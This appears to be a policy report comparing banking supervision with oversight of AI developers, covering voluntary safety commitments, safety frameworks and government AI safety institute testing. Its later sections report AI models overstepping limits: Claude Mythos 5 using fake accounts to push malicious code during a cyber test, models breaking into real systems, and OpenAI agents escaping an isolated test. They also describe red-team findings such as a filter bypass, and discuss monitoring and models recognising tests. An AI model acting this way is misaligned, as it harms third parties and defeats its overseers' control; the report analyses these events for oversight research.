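The findings are stronger evidence that soft expectations are not enough by themselves. Australian firms knew that the standards applied to AI, but many lacked the controls to meet them. Large Singaporean banks had written their own principles, and some still lacked the controls to apply them. The ECB found the same problem with climate risk in 2022, when more than half of large banks had procedures they had not properly implemented. In each case the supervisor also had the power to back up its expectations, which a purely advisory body would lack.

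### Questions about frontier AI and cyberattacks

In 2026, supervisors also began to question banks about frontier models. These models can help attackers find weaknesses in software, and banks may struggle to control agents built on them. APRA named Claude Mythos, from the US developer Anthropic, as an example of a model that could make attacks faster and more common.

In June, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks detailed questions about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). They asked whether an AI system could access data it was not supposed to, whether the bank could shut the system down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's security standards.

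The questions were meant only to help supervisors understand how banks used AI, but they may have prompted some banks to check whether they could shut a system down.

By October, supervisors were asking more pointed questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) relied on six unnamed people familiar with the matter. It reported that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether AI agents helped defend their computers and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB went further and pressed banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. That month, the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks.

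Other authorities publicly appealed to firms. Buzzacott recorded that in May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury jointly urged firms to strengthen their defences against frontier AI. In July MAS and Singapore's banking association set up a taskforce to address the same threat. APRA told firms to fix known software weaknesses faster and to test code written by AI.

It is much less clear what banks did in response. APRA heard "clear recognition" from firms that they needed a "step change" in their cyber practices, but this doesn't show that they have made one. Anand and colleagues describe questions, worries and plans, but no completed change in any bank's defences. In Britain, an industry group that the Bank of England helps to lead has published two scenarios of AI-assisted attacks. These give firms a better way to test themselves, but don't show whether their defences would hold.

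Banks have good reason to keep such evidence private, because describing a repaired weakness could help an attacker find the next one. They also have more reason to follow advice on cyberattacks than on many other AI risks, because a successful attack can stop their business and drive away customers. Advice may therefore work unusually well here, even without a threat of penalties. But if banks do strengthen their defences, it will be hard to tell how much supervisors contributed, because banks already had their own reasons to act.

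Supervisors could still publish combined results for banks without exposing any one of them. They could report how many days a typical large bank takes to fix a critical software flaw, or how many hours it needs to restore payments from backups in a test. If they questioned some banks later than others, they could also use these figures to check whether questioning banks had changed their results.

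## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments to governments?

AI developers have mostly kept promises that required little sacrifice, but they have often fallen short on those that might slow them down or let outsiders check their work. No supervisor had the power to enforce these promises, although breaking them might have led to stricter laws. They are therefore a better test of guidance without enforcement power than any evidence from banking.

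### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House on 21 July 2023, according to a law firm's briefing, Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. They promised to:

- test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, partly through outside testers;
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
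- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance with watermarks;
- publish each model's abilities, limits and safety tests;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies did so.

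Sixteen organisations made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. Nine had already signed commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025.

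The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), says a framework should set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain what the company will do if a model reaches them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold. They could change their approach as the science developed, but had to give their reasons publicly.

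The Seoul promise is easier to check than most of those made to the White House, because anyone can see whether a company published a framework by the deadline.

### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents contained enough evidence that it was doing what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises, which doesn't explain, for example, how much a company must do to count as "advancing privacy".

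OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average is 53.3 percent in the results section of the published paper, 54 percent in its abstract and 52.3 percent in an earlier draft by Wang and colleagues.

The average hides large differences between individual indicators:

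| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report how people should not use them | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every danger on the White House list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

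Companies did best on the commitments they had their own reasons to keep. Describing a new model's abilities helps to sell it, but the benefits of showing a government unpublished information are less obvious. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared such information, through testing agreements with the US AI safety institute.

Protecting model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two of the three available points. (The results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but that cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks. The highest possible average would then be 20.8 percent.)

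These scores can understate what companies do in private. The companies never promised to publish evidence for most of their commitments, and describing their defences in detail may help a thief. Meta scored zero on weight security because it had published too little to earn a point, but it may still have protected its unreleased models.

The scores can also overstate safety. The signatories averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got the points without making any models that produce either. Every company earned a point for having a forum for sharing information just by joining a consortium run by the US institute. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety groups, although encryption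 on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

A published description of a test also reveals little about how carefully the company ran it. Before releasing its GPT-4o model in May 2024, OpenAI squeezed its internal safety testing into one week, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. One insider said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI told the newspaper it had not cut corners on safety.

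### Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed frameworks before the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The March 2025 edition, published a few weeks after the deadline, counted twelve frameworks. The nine new ones came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

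Progress then stopped, and METR listed the same twelve companies in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, records that Mistral, Z.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing that qualified. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The ECB responded to similar delays over climate risk with binding deadlines and daily penalties, but the governments behind the Seoul commitments had no such option.

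Counting documents also makes the companies that published look more compliant than they were. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. xAI had published only a draft and did not finish it until August.

The frameworks mostly consist of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". For example, if an OpenAI model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before release. If a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, the framework requires those safeguards during development as well.

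All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. In December 2025, METR counted only nine that set conditions for halting a release and eight that set conditions for halting development. Six companies covered both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published conditions for both of the steps they promised to take in an extreme case.

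In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare the twelve documents with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven had no role for internal audit, and none promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

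Lack of knowledge explains only part of the companies' low scores. Low scores are to be expected when a young industry is measured against the practices of industries with decades of experience. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents rather than their practices, so a low grade does not prove that a company manages risk poorly. The large US banks that got extra supervisory attention took less risk but were no more likely to have a chief risk officer. A developer could similarly be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

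### Missing tests and late reports

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the White House commitments. Meta replied that it did test whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be an early sign of the same ability. Stein-Perlman also found that OpenAI's reward programme for people who report flaws excluded flaws in its models. Programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The commitment on reporting flaws was so vague that these programmes arguably satisfied it.

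Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, but took about three weeks to publish a model card, which summarises what a model can do and how the company tested it. Google said the release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report of its own, saying it was not a frontier model.

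Neither company clearly broke the Seoul text, which sets no date for such reports and covers only frontier models. The text defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, but lets each company decide which of its products qualify. A bank examiner can reject a bank's view that a risky product falls outside the rules, but only journalists, researchers and politicians could object to the AI companies' decisions, usually after the release.

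In a broader reply to its critics, Mistral told Axios that customers can build in the safety controls they need because it publishes its model weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. But this does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised. Meta published one while also releasing model weights.

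### Fuller documents, looser promises

Companies have since added a good deal to their frameworks. By mid-2026, Google DeepMind's framework covered manipulation of people, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the use of models inside the company. Meta had described in more detail how it identifies risks and promised to publish how it intends its models to behave. It had also extended its reward programme for reporting flaws to cover some catastrophic risks.

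Some additions changed what companies did as well as their written policies. METR reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had let a METR staff member spend three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and that the tester found several new weaknesses. METR also published a review of Anthropic's report on whether one of its models might sabotage the company's work. These reviews are closer to a bank examination than anything in the original promises, although Anthropic could have refused them.

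The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to tell each other about threats, flaws and dangerous abilities. In February 2026 the Forum said its members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what kind of information it was.

However, some companies also loosened the commitments that would restrict them most. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival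 behaves less carefully.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time and could check on each other. A developer can argue that pausing alone would only let a more reckless one take the lead. Cautious Czech mortgage lenders faced a similar problem. But if two developers each promise to stop only when the other does, neither has to stop to keep its promise.

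Whether these revisions break the Seoul commitments is debatable. The text lets companies change their approach, but its promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably dangerous model has no exception for competition. The text also requires companies to explain their changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Frequent revision makes the changes harder to follow, and Anthropic has issued five versions of its framework in 2026, from 3.0 to 3.4.

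### Did the promises change what companies did?

The timing of the frameworks is the best evidence that the Seoul promise had some effect. More than half of the twelve appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and all twelve existed by March. At least seven companies therefore published within about three months of each other, around the deadline. They might have written frameworks eventually, but so many are unlikely to have finished at that time without the promise.

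That is a change on paper, and the three companies with the most developed frameworks had already published theirs before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the summit, so the approaching summit may have led it to publish sooner. The promise probably spread an existing practice to other companies more than it changed what the leaders did.

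Nobody has compared signatories with similar non-signatories to find out whether signing changed anything else. The Future of Life Institute's index offers a rough substitute, because two of the nine companies graded in July 2026 had not signed at Seoul. Seven experts graded the companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Grade (score) |
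|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Before the summit | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed | Before the summit | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Before the summit | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Signed | After the summit | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Signed | None | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Signed | After the summit | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | F (0.47) |
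| Mistral | Signed | None | F (0.33) |

The seven signatories average 1.45 on the index and the two non-signatories 0.67, but most of that gap comes from three signatories that already had frameworks. Without those three, the signatories' average falls to 0.80. Part of the remaining gap may exist because companies get some credit on the index for signing voluntary commitments. The signatories also did not clearly improve more over time. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta's grade rose, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai and xAI fell.

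This comparison is inconclusive because it includes only two non-signatories, both Chinese. The grades also reflect the judgement of people who worry about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic risk, as Axios noted, and several of its reviewers share that concern. The index isn't fully independent of the study by Stelling and colleagues, since their organisation, SaferAI, supplied the indicators and some of the evidence for the index's section on frameworks. The retreat from pause pledges is stronger evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

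In the study by Wang and colleagues, companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so the two-month head start probably mattered little. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

The kind of company that signed seems to matter more than when it signed. Inflection signed in July but scored 36.7 percent, the same as several companies that signed in September, though it had also lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4 percent, and all were large developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024. Ten of the original 16 signatories to the Seoul commitments published a framework, compared with two of the four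 that joined days before the deadline, but four companies are too few to show a pattern.

### A draft for later law

Voluntary commitments can give lawmakers a basis for regulation even when companies keep them poorly. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said formal regulation would eventually have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Supporters of the White House commitments told Transformer that voluntary measures were quicker than legislation and let policymakers see how possible rules work in practice.

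California's Senate Bill 53 has since made safety frameworks mandatory for large developers, which must write, publish and comply with one. Companies that sign the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must give theirs to regulators. METR's December 2025 edition sets extracts from both texts beside the companies' own frameworks, which share much of the same structure, including thresholds for dangerous abilities. Mistral has signed the EU code, so it may give regulators the kind of document it never published after Seoul.

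Lawmakers could have copied the three earlier frameworks without any summit. But by 2025 they could point to twelve companies in several countries that had written a framework, which made it harder to argue that the task was impractical. They could also use the Seoul text's list of what a framework should contain, which many developers had already accepted.

The laws also inherit the frameworks' weaknesses. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Most of the frameworks they studied use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a company could skip those steps without clearly violating its framework. Penalizing violations also gives developers a reason to promise less.

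## What changes when an AI safety institute tests a company's models?

When a government institute tests an AI model, the developer often fixes the specific weaknesses the institute finds, sometimes within a day. There is much less public evidence that a test has changed a decision to release a model. The institutes need developers' consent to see unreleased models, and developers decide much of what the public learns about the results.

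### What the two institutes can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests advanced models, usually before release, measuring dangerous abilities such as hacking and looking for ways around the safeguards against misuse. AISI also builds testing tools. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running tests.

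AISI cannot make a company share a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It also listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release among ten gaps in British policy.

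The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also works through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major new models before and after release. It focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

CAISI may have more influence than its own powers suggest, because other parts of the US government have pressured developers. In July 2026 the Trump administration began dictating which organisations could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story. It had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. Even so, a developer that ignores a White House request probably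 has more to lose than one that ignores AISI.

Neither institute is free to publish everything it learns. Testers see unreleased models and trade secrets on terms agreed with the developer, and an institute that published against a developer's wishes might lose access to the next model. Institutes still publish some unfavorable results, as AISI did in 2026 with its tests of Claude Mythos 5.

### One test, from access to publication

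To find out how good Anthropic's Mythos 5 was at hacking, AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. Testers gave the model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. They deliberately gave it internet access, which was AISI's normal practice at the time.

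Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI was testing the model's skill, but its most important finding was about the model's behaviour. It published an incident report on 4 August.

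Anthropic responded on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which described changes it had made over the previous month. It blamed weak operational security and two faults in its models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and would do harm to complete a narrow task. AISI also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's response was due to AISI. Five days before AISI's report, Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. It would probably have made some of the changes anyway.

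Anthropic and AISI each published a longer analysis on 23 October, 80 days after the first report. According to XenoSpectrum, both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Anthropic may have improved its training, or the newer models may have been able to tell they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act in ordinary use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the training explanation, so AISI's analysis is valuable even though it did not settle the question.

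### Fixes that followed a finding

The clearest examples of fixes come from 2025. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other sites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

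AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed its software, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests.

Anthropic described a larger change the same month, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institutes had found a way to disguise harmful requests on almost any subject so that they got past Anthropic's filters. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

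In each of these cases, a tester reported a weakness and the company made a change it could identify. This is better evidence of a change in practice than a published safety framework, because the tester can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. But the fixes were a much smaller burden than delaying a product, and the developers had their own reasons to make them, as companies did with the White House commitments they kept best.

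The public evidence also comes mostly from the companies that made the fixes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a government report, write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but this figure does not show how many the developers fixed. Unrepaired flaws usually stay secret, so a company can announce the flaws it fixed quickly without disclosing the rest.

Preparing for an outside review is sometimes enough to uncover a problem. Before Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins, it had searched about 141,000 test records for similar cases. In August, while collecting records to share with the non-profit METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026 (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others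 as serious. METR had not yet found anything itself, but without its request the fourth incident might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Changes to release decisions are much harder to document. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed delaying the Mythos model among the safety measures that cost the company money. The delay changed a release, but Mowshowitz's summary does not attribute it to an outside test. A decision to delay usually has several causes, such as the company's own tests, government pressure and unfinished safeguards, and even the people who made it may not know which was decisive.

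Tests may affect releases even though there are no public cases of this. A company may postpone a launch for two weeks after a bad result and tell nobody. It may also strengthen a model's safeguards before a test because it knows AISI will attack them, in which case a clean result would not show the test's main benefit.

### When testers get no access, or too little

In September 2026 AISI lost access to some of the most important new models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. This concern is reasonable if a model is good at finding flaws in widely used software, but the request made AISI's access depend on a foreign government as well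 as on the companies.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from all but a set of US organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House request covered these models too.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The report came 17 days after the request became public, but 19 days after the companies launched the three models. If AISI had not seen the models by then, it was too late to test them before release.

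The episode is also a case of moral suasion, since Anthropic appears to have complied with what most reports describe as a request, not a legal order. Two governments wanted different things from Anthropic, and it followed the one with more power over it.

Testers can also have too little access to reach a firm conclusion. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that METR had not seen any public model solve, so METR could not tell how much more it could do. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on limited information from Anthropic. A firmer conclusion would have required harder tasks as well as more time with the model.

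A short test is especially likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of runs. A tester who does 43 runs, as AISI did with Mythos 5, has about a 65 percent chance of missing it (0.99 to the power of 43). Lowering that chance to 5 percent would take about 300 runs. The number of runs therefore matters a great deal when a company reports that an institute tested its model and found no serious problem.

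The Commons committee listed AISI's lack of legal powers to obtain models among the gaps it wants the government to close. Less than three weeks after the committee's report, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds pointed out that most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and warned that a British law could cause the country to lose access to foreign technology.

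The events of September support both sides. They showed that AISI can lose access overnight when that access depends on goodwill. But a British law might not have helped, because the companies would have had to choose between obeying it and following their own government's wishes, and could have kept the models out of Britain.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is a useful comparison because it is private and has no legal powers, yet it has sometimes seen more of a company's internal evidence than a tester who receives only a model. Since 2025 it has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Most of these reviews were narrower than an independent investigation, because METR critiqued the evidence Anthropic presented.

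The exchanges have involved substantive questions and corrections. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions during an earlier review and shared a draft of its internal criticism. In May 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small to show much. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence outside the report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

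In August Anthropic published a second, much longer *Risk Report* (2026). A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". To support the "low" rating, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive faults it did not know about, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

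METR responded in October with Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a reader of that version would assume.

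Agreement of this kind may not last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing it (a 2 percent chance), inclined to cause it (5 percent) and able to get past the safeguards (20 percent). If all three figures are right, the overall risk is 0.02 percent. A reviewer who trusts only the first figure can conclude that the risk is below 2 percent, but not how far below. If the next model has a 40 percent chance of being capable enough, that reviewer can no longer call the risk low, even if nothing else has changed.

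The October review was also fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such sharp criticism. But when a company can veto reviews, readers cannot be sure that the published ones are typical of those it receives.

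METR has since obtained better terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff computers, office space and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team has. Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese news article that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first result of closer access. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could say whether anything had been removed and whether it mattered to METR's conclusions.

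The November finding is more specific than the October ones, which suggests that access to internal data helped. But the two reviews covered different subjects, so access may not fully explain the difference. Anthropic sets the threshold itself, and METR cannot make the company respond if a model has crossed it.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and cites METR's disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are fair objections to relying on METR as a regulator, but they do less to undermine its value as a critic, since it has published findings that Anthropic presumably did not welcome.

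OpenAI also widened the monitoring of its own AI agents around the time of an outside review by METR in 2026.

### Can staff speak freely to testers?

Outside testers depend on company employees who can explain how a system works, correct a misunderstanding or mention a problem the testers did not ask about. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

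OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

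Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. The company has a legitimate need to protect secrets, but the dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if its account is accurate. An engineer who is unsure whether an answer is allowed may refer the question to a lawyer or leave out an awkward detail, and the tester may not find out.

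Clear written permission would reduce this problem. A company could agree in advance which staff may speak to a tester, what they may discuss and how to handle secrets, so that employees do not have to guess. The Commons committee also listed weak whistleblower protection among its ten gaps. Such protection matters most when an employee wants to report serious wrongdoing, but much of what a tester needs to know comes up in ordinary conversations, long before anyone would consider whistleblowing.

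## How far do the lessons of banking supervision carry over to AI safety institutes?

An AI safety institute can copy many of a bank supervisor's methods, such as staying in close contact with firms, comparing them with one another and criticizing them privately. But in almost every case where those methods worked, the bank supervisors also had legal powers, and the institutes have almost none. Laws in Europe and some US states now create some of these powers but mostly give them to other bodies.

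### Bank supervisors and AI safety institutes compared

| Feature | Bank supervisor | AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Can examine a bank by law | Needs the developer's consent |
| Continuous presence | Keeps teams at the largest banks and regularly examines the rest | Mostly runs short tests around a release |
| Confidential ratings | Gives ratings that affect a bank's plans to expand | Gives none |
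| Backing power | Can issue orders and fines | Has none of its own, though its government may press a developer |
| Staff expertise | Knows banking well but is still learning about AI | Tests models well but sees less of how a company makes decisions |
| Number of firms | Thousands in the United States | A few frontier developers |
| Observability of the conduct | Can check loans and payments, but finds internal controls harder to judge | Can check a model's answers, but seldom sees training or internal use |
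| Competitive pressure | Strong where rivals can take the business | Very strong, because developers race to release better models |
| Ease of moving the activity elsewhere | Loans can move to nonbanks | Developers can launch abroad first or keep a model for internal use |

The institutes' main advantage is that they deal with few firms. The ECB persuaded most of about 100 banks to hold back dividends, and an institute has far fewer companies to follow up with. Developers also value the skills of its testers, who have found flaws that the companies missed.

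An AI safety institute has a harder time checking what a developer does than a banking supervisor has checking a bank. The ECB could see whether a bank had paid a dividend, and an institute can repeat an attack to see whether a developer has fixed a flaw. But an institute usually can't see how a company trains a model or uses it before release, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened at that stage. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent that.

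Competition also puts more pressure on developers than on most banks. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. A company may sincerely want all developers to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone.

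A developer can avoid scrutiny by using a model only inside the company. When a risky loan moves from a bank to a nonbank, researchers can still find it in market data, but outsiders may find no evidence of a model that never leaves the company.

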